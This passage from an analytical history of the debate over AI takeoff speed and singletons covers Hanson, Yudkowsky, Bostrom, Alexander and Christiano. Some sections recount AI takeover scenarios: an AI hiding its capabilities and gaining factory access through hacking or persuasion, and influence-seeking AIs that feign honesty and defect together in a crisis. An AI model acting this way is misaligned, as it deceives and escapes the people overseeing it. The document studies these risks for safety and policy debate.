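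In "Singletons Rule OK" (30 November 2008), Yudkowsky described what he feared from a world of many independent powers. If any of them could attack any other, all would have to spend huge resources on defence and deterrence. Without a central system for selling unclaimed parts of the universe, the powers would race to seize them. And nobody could stop an owner from torturing minds in private. He imagined a serial killer's digital descendant who used the power of a star to run a vast population of captive minds and could fight off any rescuers.

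Treaties might reduce the first two harms, but preventing torture requires more. A ban on slavery in a world of digital minds works only if somebody can control what people do with their own computers. A dictator would want the same power, so the remedy is most dangerous in Yudkowsky's most moving example.

Yudkowsky wanted common rules even if there was no foom. If minds improved too slowly for one to take over, he would try to get uploads to set up a constitution, with a majority vote controlling the highest level of the system. He said that a good future needed certain stable rules everywhere, though perhaps not a singleton. Rules that nobody could escape might still count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition.

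Yudkowsky called this plan his "line of retreat", meaning what he would do if his forecast was wrong, and asked Hanson for his. Hanson said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight for himself or for those who most shared his values. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was giving up too early. He said someone who came to believe in sudden local jumps should first look for ways to avoid the war, perhaps by slowing AI down and improving human abilities instead.

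### The race for unclaimed stars

Yudkowsky took the idea of a race for the universe from Hanson's own work. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlers who send "seeds" from star to star. A seed lands, builds up resources for time s, and launches N new seeds. Each flies a distance x at speed v, and one in A survives, so a colony founds G = N/A new colonies on average. Ignoring the time needed to stop, each generation takes T = s + x/v, and the frontier advances at speed x/T. Whoever lands first keeps the star, because claims are hard to enforce against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

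Suppose each colony at the frontier founds two successors on average, so G is 2. A family of settlers could launch sooner with fewer seeds, or fly faster and lose more of them, and still not die out. Any branch that did this would reach the next stars first. The same reasoning applies until G falls to 1, when the settlers can go no faster without dying out. This would happen even if nobody wanted it, as long as settlers differ, their descendants resemble them, and the race goes on long enough.

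Small differences eventually matter a great deal. Suppose one group moves outward at 10% of the speed of light, while another spends a little more on comfort and moves at 9.9%. Even if the comfortable group leaves a thousand years earlier, the other group overtakes it after 100,000 years, about 10,000 light-years from Earth, and most of our galaxy is farther away than that.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) explained when a central authority could still prevent this. While technology near Earth improves quickly, the authority can send faster ships after anyone who breaks the rules. Once progress slows, nobody can catch settlers who have a long lead. Common rules would therefore have to exist before then, which supports Yudkowsky's wish to settle the matter early.

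But Hanson's model does not imply that almost everyone lives like the frontier settlers, who take what they can use quickly, leave the rest and move on. A family could stay near the front while occasionally leaving a few people behind, and Hanson assumed that even a moderately developed colony could defend itself with few resources. The regions behind the frontier might then become busy and well populated, with values that depended on who had happened to stay. Yudkowsky's picture of a universe mostly wasted on seizing and defending resources is more extreme than what this model implies.

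Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He neither praised nor criticised the result, and thought settlers could find value and happiness in their hard lives. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe, points out that ships that could travel very long distances would need few generations, leaving selection less time to work.

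In *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assumed that people had solved the technical problem of alignment and asked whether good values could still lose to "locust-like" ones that seek only growth and power. One commenter guessed that leaving the locusts alone might reduce the future's expected value by about 20%, but wanted serious precautions if attackers had the advantage in space.

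### Competition that leaves nobody to enjoy the results

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued that competition could remove everything people value without any war or disaster. In one of his scenarios, uploads rent mental abilities from each other, first to do arithmetic, then to choose their words, and finally to make their decisions. Those who keep doing these things themselves lose business to more efficient rivals. The economy might end up full of clever systems but contain nobody who is conscious.

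In his other scenario the workers are conscious but have no fun, because endless dull work is the most productive way to live. Humour, music and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help uploads. Some of these pleasures may have evolved to advertise health or intelligence, as a peacock's tail does. An upload could prove the same qualities more efficiently by hiring an auditor to inspect its mind.

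Bostrom distinguished two ways of losing such a competition. People who enjoy life might die out, or they might survive with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Suppose they own half of everything and their wealth grows by 2% a year, while their joyless rivals' wealth grows by 2.2%. After a thousand years, the people who enjoy life are about 400 million times richer but own only 12% of the total. Their rivals have taken nothing from them, but because growth cannot continue forever, the rivals now hold most of what they could have used to create more good lives. Bostrom thought that even this would be a disaster because of the lost opportunity.

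Bostrom considered trying to prevent joyless competitors from arising, but some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and a society that banned all risky changes would stagnate. Alternatively, laws could make a good life competitive by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidising minds that enjoy themselves. A country that passed such laws alone would fall behind less scrupulous ones, so he concluded that only a singleton could make them work.

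Bostrom's conclusion depends on what happens to a country that falls behind. If defence takes as few resources as Hanson assumed for distant colonies, the country can keep its taxes and its way of life but has to accept a smaller share of the universe. If stronger neighbours can conquer it, it has to copy them or disappear. Bostrom also said that he did not know whether evolution would go this way, and that even if a singleton were the only remedy, what to promote now would be a separate question.

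### Hanson's case against a world government

Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind. He objected to the total war that might be needed to create one. When Yudkowsky asked him on 15 December what he would do with unlimited power, Hanson imagined a dozen people around a magic ring that would make its owner invincible. He said that if they could not make a deal and someone was about to grab the ring, he would take it himself if he thought he would use it better. He accepted that the others might kill him before he reached it.

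He did not mind Yudkowsky's planning for such power, but worried that people who overestimated its chances would neglect more important problems.

In later writing Hanson also objected to what a world government might do after a peaceful start. *Will World Government Rot?* grants that it could prevent wars between states, support trade and deal with global problems such as climate change. But without outside competitors it could suppress dissent more easily, and one failure, such as a lasting totalitarian regime or a decision that destroyed civilisation, could affect the whole world.

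Hanson's new argument was that a world government might decay. Engineers keep adding features to large programs until the parts are so entangled that it is easier to start again. Laws also become harder to change, old firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. Industries with many competing firms, by contrast, keep improving because new firms can replace old ones. Hanson asked which of these patterns a world government would follow, and whether keeping it simple would help.

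These comparisons do not show that a world government must decay, and decay might even be welcome if it brought down a tyranny. They are more useful as a warning that a failing world government would be hard to replace. Engineers can write a new program while the old one is running, and a badly governed country has neighbours that can offer an example or take in its people, but a world government would have no neighbours. Bostrom made a similar point in 2005, writing that all the eggs would be in one basket. A good singleton might therefore deliberately keep different societies within it.

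Hanson's *Beware Competent World Govt* warns of a world government that works too well. Hanson has long proposed "futarchy", in which people vote on goals and prediction markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. He had hoped that a large futarchy with the right long-term goal would prevent civilisation from collapsing. He later worried about one whose goal was to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents happy. It might prevent any rival from arising while cultural changes made the population shrink comfortably towards extinction.

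### What each wanted to pass on

Hanson contrasted his hopes with Yudkowsky's in "Two Visions of Heritage" on 9 December 2008. He thought people had inherited the innovations in their cells and minds and in the habits of hunting, farming and industry. He thought competition had produced most of these innovations gradually, and that they contained both beliefs and values. He wanted to avoid disasters so that this inheritance could keep growing, and he expected values to change as it grew.

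In Hanson's account of Yudkowsky's vision, a few geniuses design a mind that remakes everything from its own architecture and raw data. If they are wise, it loves what they told it to love, but otherwise the universe becomes a random horror. Hanson called the result "a God to rule us all".

Yudkowsky said this was not even a poor representation of his views. Under Coherent Extrapolated Volition, an AI would work out what human beings would want after reflection, find where their wishes agreed, and replace its own code with whatever had the most coherent support. Programmers would not tell it what to love. He personally hoped for an AI that would set up better rules, fade into the background and finally disappear when nobody needed it, but he thought he had no right to program even that hope directly.

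Hanson answered that an abstract preference was still Yudkowsky's own, and that many people would see an attempt to impose it as an act of war. Yudkowsky compared this to calling George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. He argued that someone who divides a pie fairly does show a preference for fairness, but is not on the same moral level as someone who takes the whole pie. This deals with the charge of selfishness, but it does not show that other people agreed to let him do the dividing.

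Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on what to do with unlimited power than their posts suggest. Hanson would first think very carefully and ask for advice, and he warned against sudden moves. Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition would also delay the decision until someone or something had thought harder about it. Yudkowsky did not think waiting was blameless, because sick people stay sick while whoever holds the power thinks. But he said that someone who did not trust themselves to avoid destroying the world would be right to do nothing.

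Hanson's vision also has a weakness. He expected future societies to enforce the limited property rights that kept the peace, but not a system that gave most of their income to a few survivors from our time. When Yudkowsky asked how exactly a poor majority of AIs would reject the old system, Hanson said he would consider writing about it. That expectation makes his advice to live from investments less reassuring, because if large fortunes survive only while the majority tolerates them, people depend on later generations' values as well as on their own savings.

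### A permanent mistake and a slow drift

A benevolent singleton could still make a mistake it cannot undo. For example, it might aim for as many happy lives in the galaxy as possible, wrongly conclude that a kind of digital mind that needs little computing power is conscious, and fill every star system with such minds. The galaxy would then contain almost no conscious beings, though nobody intended harm. Yudkowsky would accept that this could happen, since he thought a single misstep could be fatal, and his remedy was to design the AI with enormous care. Hanson would question giving one design so much power.

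If the chance of such a mistake is 1% per century, a singleton has about a 40% chance of making it over 5,000 years. If ten powers run the same risk independently, the chance that all ten make it in that time is about one in 11,000. This is a strong argument for keeping several powers, but their mistakes may not be independent. Competition corrects only mistakes that make a society weaker. If the unconscious minds are cheaper workers, the power that makes the mistake may become richer than the others, which may then copy it or lose to it.

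A peaceful multipolar world whose values drift has the opposite problem. Each generation respects property and keeps its treaties, but cares slightly less than the last about music, friendship or privacy, until nobody values anything that people value today. Yudkowsky told Hanson that if nothing he valued would survive, people should take almost any risk to prevent that. Hanson did not want to stop such changes by force.

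Hanson does not accept every kind of drift either, as his later worry about a shrinking population shows. He objects to new values that lead a society to die out, and he relies on competition to replace such societies with more successful ones. Yudkowsky and Bostrom also object to new values that help a society grow but make its members' lives worthless. A world government would remove the competition Hanson relies on, but it might be the only way to stop such values from spreading, as Bostrom wants.

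### AIs as descendants

Hanson has since argued that much of the fear of AI is really fear of descendants with different values. He made the argument in a reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who had written about the dangers of an intelligence explosion. The reply was later reprinted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. He wrote that as change speeds up, people live to see younger generations become more powerful and adopt values their elders dislike, and that it hardly matters whether those generations are made of metal or flesh. He called people who would control every future mind's values "value totalitarians" and was wary of the power they would need, though he admitted that their approach deserved consideration.

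The person who reposted Hanson's reply objected that one could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child, so people would need reasons to think AIs resembled children in the ways that matter. Besides, nobody can build an AI without influencing its values. If developers can choose between a friendly and an unfriendly design, choosing the unfriendly one influences the AI just as much.

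In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson called AIs "literally our descendants" because they inherit our culture. He argued that natural selection favours caring about descendants even when they are very different. He compared people who fear AI to someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth in case future space settlers become more powerful. He saw no reason to take sides between Earth and space before anybody lives in space.

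In his own model of settlement, Earth can influence the settlers' behaviour only before they get too far ahead, so people who wait for a rivalry to begin may be too late to affect it. Success in natural selection also doesn't make an outcome good. Bostrom gave the example of a plague that killed every mammal, which would show that the germs were fitter but not that their victory was desirable.

In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), Hanson expects early AIs to share many human habits and values because people will build them to do human jobs. He expects their values to drift after that, as human values would have done anyway. He still relies on law and competition to keep the peace, and thinks that people who feel strongly partial to humans overestimate how different AIs will be. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* describes a conversation in which the AI researcher Katja Grace asked Hanson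 whether he was "just fine with anything". Hanson said he was trying to find out whether they agreed that human values could change to any degree over time.

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith doubts that training an AI for a human job will give it human values, or that laws will protect people once AIs have most of the military power. But he takes value drift seriously, and sees no reason to call a future good if people would still be horrified by their descendants' values after full reflection. The usual reply to this worry is that earlier people would have accepted our values after enough thought, as Aristotle might have been persuaded that slavery was wrong. Hanson cannot easily use this reply, because he thinks reason had little to do with past changes in values.

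Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling what future people will value. He argues that creating one person instead of another does not brainwash the person who never exists. But he admits that AI training is more worrying, because it does not look like creating a mind from scratch.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed to another part of Hanson's view, that AIs may not act as one group. Clever people do not unite against everyone else, because their interests differ, and anyone planning a revolt risks exposure each time they recruit someone. Another commenter replied that this made a takeover less likely only if many AIs were reliably aligned. If the AIs did unite and nobody could oppose them, they would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even if no single AI had ever pulled ahead of the rest.

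## How Bostrom and others turned the dispute into two scenarios

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued over whether to expect one dominant AI or many competitors. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) treated both as serious possibilities and asked what would determine which one came about. He spent most of the book on the single AI and how to control it, and one chapter on a world with many competitors.

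### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom wrote the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving an AI, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. The AI improves twice as fast if the effort doubles or the recalcitrance halves. The effort can come from the AI itself, from the project that owns it and from the rest of the world. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the AI starts to contribute more than everyone else combined.

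If an AI of intelligence I does all the work of improving itself, then dI/dt = I/R, where R is recalcitrance. The way R changes with I then determines the exponent a in dy/dt = m·y^a. The exponent is 1 if R stays constant, 0 if R rises in proportion to I, and 2 if R is proportional to 1/I.

In one of Bostrom's examples, people put in a constant effort c, recalcitrance is 1/I, where I is the AI's ability, and that ability doubles every 18 months. When the AI contributes as much as the people do, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)·I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the AI is a thousand times more capable just under 18 months after that point.

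Bostrom admitted that the formula is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms. It cannot show that a takeoff will be fast, because recalcitrance is whatever number makes the equation true. His case for a fast takeoff depends on his reasons for thinking that recalcitrance will be low when AI is near human level.

One reason is what Bostrom called a hardware overhang. When somebody first writes human-level software, there may already be enough computers to run vast numbers of copies. This was a good guess, since the chips that train a large model can then run many copies of it. Another reason is a content overhang, meaning written material the AI has not yet learned from. Bostrom imagined a program that understands text as well as a ten-year-old and masters the whole Library of Congress within weeks. But developers used up most of this overhang early, by training language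 models on much of the internet long before the models could do most human jobs.

Bostrom also quoted Yudkowsky's remark that people put the "village idiot" and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, though they are almost at the same point on a scale that includes mice. On this view, an AI might seem stupid for decades and then cross the whole human range in a month. Language models have taken years to cross it and have done so unevenly, beating experts at some tasks while failing at easy ones.

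### From the length of a takeoff to a decisive lead

Bostrom measured a takeoff from when an AI matches an ordinary adult to when it is vastly more capable than all of humanity was in 2014. In a fast takeoff, which lasts minutes, hours or days, people can rely only on what they prepared beforehand. A moderate one lasts months or years, which gives governments time to use existing institutions but not to build new ones. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, which leaves time for treaties and for training new experts. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was the least likely.

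Bostrom called a lead a decisive strategic advantage if it would let its holder dominate the world completely. To see how large leads tend to be, he looked at six military and space technologies of the Cold War. The gap between the United States and the Soviet Union ranged from one month, for human spaceflight, to five years, for missiles whose warheads can hit separate targets. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. He concluded that two projects are very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time and very likely to go through a slow one together. With a moderate takeoff, either outcome is possible.

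Suppose a project leads its rival by six months, and an AI's capability grows a thousandfold during its takeoff. If the takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader finishes more than five months before its rival begins. If it lasts five years and capability doubles at regular intervals, the leader is never more than twice as capable as its rival, because 1,000^(0.5/5) is about 2.

But growth may not be steady. Suppose capability rises tenfold in the first four and a half years and a hundredfold in the last six months. When the leader finishes, a rival six months behind has had only the tenfold gain, so the leader is a hundred times more capable. Bostrom compared this to two cyclists on a hill, where the one in front pulls away when he starts down the other side. In Bostrom's own example, a takeoff lasts a year and reaches the crossover after nine months. A project with a six-month lead finishes three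 months before its rival reaches the crossover.

These examples assume that the rival learns nothing from the leader. Bostrom thought imitation would usually help the rival catch up, but that a rival too far behind might be unable to use what it copied. So far, AI companies have stayed close enough to copy each other.

The leader might also choose not to use its advantage. The United States had the only nuclear weapons for four years and did not conquer the world. Bostrom gave several reasons why people hold back. One is that if sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power from the rest, thirty-five of the sixty could then turn on the other twenty-five, so everyone has some reason to keep the existing rules. A single AI would not have this problem. It might also accept gambles that states refuse. No government would risk all its territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much,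 but an AI that values ten times the territory exactly ten times as much would be indifferent to that gamble, and would accept it if the chance rose to 11%.

### One AI, and a crowded world that may not last

Bostrom's account of the single AI is close to Yudkowsky's, including the claim that most goals would give it reason to seek resources. In his takeover story, an AI improves itself, hides how capable it has become, and uses hacking, money or persuasion to get access to laboratories and factories. It then either attacks people or, if it is sure nobody can interfere, starts covering the Earth with solar panels and other installations, and people die as a result.

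The chapter on multipolar worlds begins with wages. Bostrom compares human workers to horses, which carriages and ploughs made more useful before cars and tractors replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Unlike horses, people own capital, which earned about 30% of world income when Bostrom wrote. If machines did all the work, the owners of capital would get nearly all the income. He calculated that paying seven billion people $90,000 a year would have cost ten times the world's output at the time, but would cost only about 3% of world output after two more centuries of growth at the twentieth century's pace. An intelligence explosion might bring that growth much sooner.

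This would help people only if they kept their property. In a note, Bostrom reports Shulman's point that if digital society runs a thousand times faster than ours, someone with fifty years left to live needs its laws to hold for 50,000 years of its own history. Even if the risk of a catastrophe is 0.01% in each of those years, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.9999^50,000, or about 0.7%.

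The workers in this economy are mostly copied minds, as in Hanson's forecast. Bostrom doubted that their legal freedom would matter much, because investors would choose to copy workers who were happy to hand back anything they earned above their running costs.

Bostrom thought such a world might not stay divided. If two projects came out of the takeoff three days apart, with AIs that did research a thousand times faster than people, the leader could do more than eight years of human-speed research in those three days. A new breakthrough could then give it the decisive advantage it had lacked. He added that this would not happen if ideas also leaked a thousand times faster.

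The powers might instead form a singleton by treaty. To check for cheating, they could test each other's leaders with reliable lie detectors, though a leader could order a secret weapon and then have the memory erased. They might therefore set up an agency strong enough to overrule all of them, which would itself be a singleton. Bostrom thought this could happen almost at once. People who hope to avoid the dangers of one AI by having many may only be postponing the problem of what goals the final authority will have.

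### What Bostrom took from the debaters

Bostrom described Hanson as the economist most closely associated with his model of a crowded economy and as a pioneer in the subject. He also used Hanson's growth modes in his opening chapter, including the possibility that the economy would next double every two weeks, but did not put much weight on them. He quoted Yudkowsky on the scale of intelligence and discussed Yudkowsky's idea of Coherent Extrapolated Volition. He took from Shulman the idea of superorganisms, which are groups of ems willing to die for a common goal, and a long passage on staffing an army and a police force with identical loyal copies. He thanked all three in his acknowledgements.

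Elsewhere Bostrom used Yudkowsky's and Hanson's ideas or vocabulary without naming a source. "Optimization power" was Yudkowsky's term, and Hanson had distinguished an AI's content from its architecture. Bostrom also compared an em who loses a day's memories to someone who forgets a party, as Hanson had in 1994. These similarities do not show where he got each idea, or that he took the two scenarios from the 2008 debate, and neither do the passages where he credited the two men. Several years before the debate, he had written about singletons and about competition that destroys everything people value, and the debaters had borrowed the word "singleton" from him.

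### Hanson's reply

In a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson responded to Bostrom's book. He praised its analysis of what would follow from a local takeoff but thought Bostrom had given no argument for expecting one. Hanson had read a few dozen reviews of the book, and only two raised this objection.

Hanson asked how one small project could get better at improving software than the rest of the world. Better software might help people write more software, but that would be as true outside the project as inside it. If the project kept its discoveries private, it would also lose the income from selling them. Hanson thought an AI with broad abilities would need thousands of good modules, far more than one project could invent. He compared Bostrom's picture to that of someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging one and waving it about in the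 town square.

Hanson also objected to Bostrom's graph of a takeoff, in which flat lines mark the ability of one person and of all humanity. The lines are flat because Bostrom fixed them at their 2014 levels, but Hanson took them to mean that the rest of the world hardly improves while the project advances rapidly. The fixed levels still help Hanson's case, because an AI that has overtaken the humanity of 2014 may have many rivals that have done the same.

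Most of Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance share the weakness that they don't favor any one project, because cheap computers and unread libraries are available to everyone. His best answer to Hanson is that a project needs no special talent for innovation at the outset if it starts improving rapidly months before anyone else. Hanson would reply that no project can improve that fast alone. Bostrom and Hanson disagree about how much of the work can happen inside one project, as Hanson and Yudkowsky had in 2008.

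A reader objected under Hanson's post that large changes sometimes come from asking a new question rather than building better parts. The shipping container, for example, transformed trade using existing ships and lorries. This is a fair argument that one idea can matter enormously, but it doesn't show that the idea's inventor will end up far ahead, since other shipping companies could use containers too.

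In *The Age of Em*, Hanson restated the scenario as one in which a small team starts with a tiny share of the world's resources and makes one big innovation in AI architecture. This version is easier to test than "foom" because people can look for innovations of that size and check whether their discoverers keep them to themselves. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* and called Hanson one of the best-informed critics of a local explosion.

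### Competition as the enemy

In July 2014, the month *Superintelligence* appeared, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote about competition as a danger in its own right in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He used the name of Moloch, an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children, for what he called multipolar traps. In these traps, competitors can get ahead by giving up something they value. Once some do, the others have to follow, and they all lose what they gave up without ending up any further ahead.

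One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month. A filter that removes the waste costs $300 a month, so each farm earns $700 if everyone runs one. A farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra pollution, so he earns more with it off, whatever the others do. If all the farmers switch their filters off, they earn nothing.

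A fine of $300 a month would solve the problem, so the trap persists only where no one can collect it. A government can usually do so around a lake, but countries have no government above them. Alexander considered strict authoritarian rule as a way out, but concluded that a society that protected its values this way would probably lose to foreign rivals that did not. He put his hope in a "Gardener", something that would care about what people value and be powerful enough to stop the competition everywhere. It would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, and it would be safe only if its goals were right.

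Alexander changed Bostrom's scheme by treating the crowded world as an old and familiar danger. He quoted the multipolar chapter, but his argument did not need ems or a takeoff, since he saw the same process in arms races and ordinary business. This breadth is also a weakness, because people have escaped many such traps with laws, customs and goodwill. Someone who thinks AI will create an inescapable one has to explain why those remedies would fail. In *Moloch*, a post about the essay, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford called the idea very interesting and said the institute might study it.

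### Takeoff speed as something to choose

Writing for the Global Priorities Project in August 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord preferred a slow takeoff, lasting years or decades, to a fast one. In a slow takeoff, they argued, researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with, and a worried public might pay for hundreds of times as much safety work as before. A slow takeoff would also probably leave several powers in place, because companies would license their AIs widely and competitors would have time to catch up. They were not sure having several powers was better overall, but thought a single faulty AI would do less damage in such a world.

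They drew two conclusions that seem to conflict: people should try to make a slow takeoff more likely, but safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one. Suppose that researchers will do 100 units of safety work before a fast takeoff and 10,000 before a slow one, and that each doubling of the total helps equally. One more unit is then a hundred times as useful if the takeoff is fast. Even someone who gives a fast takeoff only a 5% chance should expect that unit to do about five times as much good in the fast scenario as in the slow one, after weighting each by its probability.

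The same person might therefore want different things as a researcher and as a planner. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example was an AI modelled on the brain, which would be hard to understand. That makes it a bad choice if a fast takeoff is certain, but it may also make the AI less able to improve itself, and so make a fast takeoff less likely. Today's neural networks are very hard to understand, yet they speed up AI research by writing code and running experiments, which doesn't require them to understand their own workings.

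### Disaster without world domination

Kaj Sotala, who had summarised the foom debate for the 2013 book, questioned whether an AI needs a decisive advantage. In "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk" (2018), he defined a "major strategic advantage" as one large enough to cause a catastrophe, such as the deaths of ten million people. An AI that can design a deadly virus might have this advantage without being able to rule the world, or even keep itself running afterwards.

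The lower threshold makes many more situations dangerous, but an AI that wants resources may gain nothing from killing millions of people if the survivors would then shut it down. It has more reason to act if it can get what it wants by threatening people. A person could also order the AI to attack.

Sotala called his scenarios disjunctive because any one of several routes is enough to cause disaster. If four independent routes each have a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 34%. In his debate with Shapira, Hanson had instead multiplied the probabilities of seven assumptions that all had to be true. Both calculations are correct only if the routes or assumptions are independent. If a single factor, such as whether developers can control an AI's goals, determined whether all four of Sotala's routes were open, the total chance of disaster might be only 10%.

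### Fast with one, slow with many

By 2018, people often discussed speed and concentration together. Christiano (2018) wrote in *Takeoff speeds* that futurists had long argued over whether AI would arrive as a breakthrough in a small group ("fast takeoff") or as a continuous acceleration across the economy or a large firm ("slow takeoff").

Pairing a fast takeoff with one project and a slow takeoff with many showed why speed matters to politics, and it helped people decide what to prepare. Those who expect a fast takeoff should work on the goals of that one project's AI now, while those who expect a slow one can put more effort into laws and treaties.

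In the caption to his graph, Bostrom himself wrote that how steep a takeoff is and how much of the world economy takes part in it are related but distinct questions. Pairing fast takeoffs with one winner and slow takeoffs with many makes it easy to forget the other two combinations. Hanson expected an economy that doubles every month, too fast for most parliaments to keep up with, and thousands of firms sharing the gains. A takeoff that lasts for years could still end with one winner, through a steep final stretch, a treaty or a coup. Even the slow takeoff Christiano described could happen inside one large firm.

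It also leaves open what goals the AIs will have. If many companies train their AIs by similar methods, the AIs may all have the same fault, and in a slow takeoff they could spread through hospitals, banks and armies before anyone finds the fault.

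## Accounts of catastrophe without a single takeover

Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* described how faults like these might end in catastrophe. Christiano expected companies and governments to use AI widely for years and still lose control of it. He thought the usual picture of catastrophe, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, was probably wrong. He kept Yudkowsky's premises that AIs may have goals nobody intended and that people may be unable to correct the mistake afterwards, but dropped the premise that one AI first outgrows the rest of the world.

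### Goals that are easy to measure

It is much easier to persuade Bob to vote for Alice than to help him decide whether she would create the kind of society he wants. Someone trying to persuade him can test thousands of messages and count which ones work, but nobody can count good decisions in the same way. Christiano thought machine learning would widen this gap, because it works best when developers can quickly score the results.

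A police force, for example, might use AI to reduce the number of reported burglaries. The AI may suggest better patrol routes, but it may also suggest a longer complaint form, which lowers the number by discouraging people from reporting. If officials notice, they can survey how safe people feel, but the AI can then look for ways to make people feel safe whether or not they are. Christiano expected people to keep making such corrections for a while. Eventually they would need AI to make the corrections too, and they would have to judge its work by another measure.

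He expected the same in business and politics. Companies would increasingly make their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Advisers would convince well-meaning investors that their money was doing good. People really would get richer for a while, so even experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Any country that slowed down would fall behind the others.

Christiano also described a sudden way to lose control. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, and an AI that seeks influence has reason to score well because useful AIs are given more work and trust. If developers favour AIs that seem honest and helpful, seeming that way becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking AIs. Developers might get an AI that roughly does the right thing before it is clever enough to pretend, but he thought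 it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

In one such account, many AIs would behave well until a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack left people unable to recover from many failures at once. Yudkowsky's payoff example, in which an AI does better by attempting a takeover when its chance of success is above 1%, shows why the AIs might then change together. A thousand AIs that each normally had a 0.5% chance of success would all work well, but if a crisis raised that chance to 5%, they would all have reason to turn on people in the same week. They would not need to recruit one another, so there would be no conspiracy for people to discover beforehand.

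AIs can fail together even if none of them wants influence. Suppose a city relies on ten automated services, and each has a 1% chance of failing in any week. If the failures are independent, five or more will happen in the same week about once in 800,000 years. If all ten services run on one model and fail only because of a fault they share, they will all fail together about once every two years.

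Small failures, such as an automated company taking its customers' money and disappearing, would give some warning. But Christiano feared that if people got good at fixing them, they might never see a medium-sized failure that persuaded them to take more expensive measures. He thought a takeoff lasting several years might not give people enough time to prevent disaster. If takeoff were fast enough, he expected essentially the same problems to arise inside one AI laboratory.

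### Hanson's reply from the economics of agency

Hanson answered Christiano the same year in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, arguing that Christiano's fear did not fit what economists know about agents, who are people paid to act for someone else, the principal. He had earlier made a similar objection to Yudkowsky, that foom did not fit what economists know about growth.

An agent usually knows things the principal cannot see, such as how hard the agent is working. Suppose a manager would accept a job for $100,000, but the owner has to add a bonus worth $20,000 on average to get the manager to work hard. Economists call the extra $20,000 an agency rent. The owner may also lose because the manager still makes some choices the owner would dislike.

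Hanson thought such losses grew roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If an agent that produces $100 and keeps 10% is replaced by an AI that produces ten times as much and also keeps 10%, the owner's share rises from $90 to $900. He read Christiano's argument as requiring the losses to grow so much faster than the benefits that people ended up far worse off. He knew of nothing in the large literature on agency that supported this. Economists usually assume in their models that agents reason perfectly, and they still tend to find modest losses.

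He asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help managing a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with a cleverer adviser, and suspected the opposite. Edward V of England is an awkward case for this view. Edward was twelve in 1483 when his uncle Richard, who was governing for him, took the throne, and the boy disappeared soon afterwards. Adult kings also lost their thrones, so one would need to compare how often child and adult kings did. But models of pay and effort usually leave out losses like Edward's.

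Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario needed unusually large rents. He said it did not, because AIs might earn ordinary rents for years and only later use their wealth and influence against people. Similarly, an employee who was never overpaid could save up for a gun and shoot their employer.

Even small rents can matter if AIs save more than people do. Suppose AIs keep 5% of the world's income and save all of it, while people receive the other 95% and save 5% of that. People then add 4.75% of world income to their wealth each year, and AIs add 5%. The AIs also earn returns on their savings, so their share keeps rising. Hanson accepted that AIs might come to own most capital if the law let them save, but he considered this a separate and well-known worry. He thought that if people own the AIs,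 most of the wealth could go to the owners, just as slave owners took most of what their slaves earned above subsistence.

Carlier and Davidson also doubted that existing models were very informative about agents far cleverer than their principals. After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal was the less rational party. Most models assume that courts can enforce contracts. The two thought this assumption would hold while AIs were about as clever as people, because people would soon stop using AIs whose contracts they could not enforce. In Christiano's scenario, however, the AIs keep their agreements until the crisis, so nobody has a reason to stop using them.

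In the discussion under their post, Hanson said they had overstated his claim. He had said only that people who expected AI to be radically different had to argue for it, not that the literature proved rents would be low. He added that anyone can criticize the assumptions of any theory, and that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do. He argued that if this regularly led to disasters that the models missed, economists would have had good reason to write better models.

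Christiano's argument needs more support for the slow loss of control than for the sudden one. Carlier and Davidson report the researcher Ben Garfinkel's objection that people have pursued measurable goals more and more intensively since the industrial revolution, while life has kept getting better. Christiano has to show that this will change when AIs understand the measures better than the people who choose them. The sudden failure he describes is closer to a palace coup than to an ordinary dispute over pay, and Carlier and Davidson suggest studying how guards have come to kill the leaders they protected.

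### Many services instead of one agent

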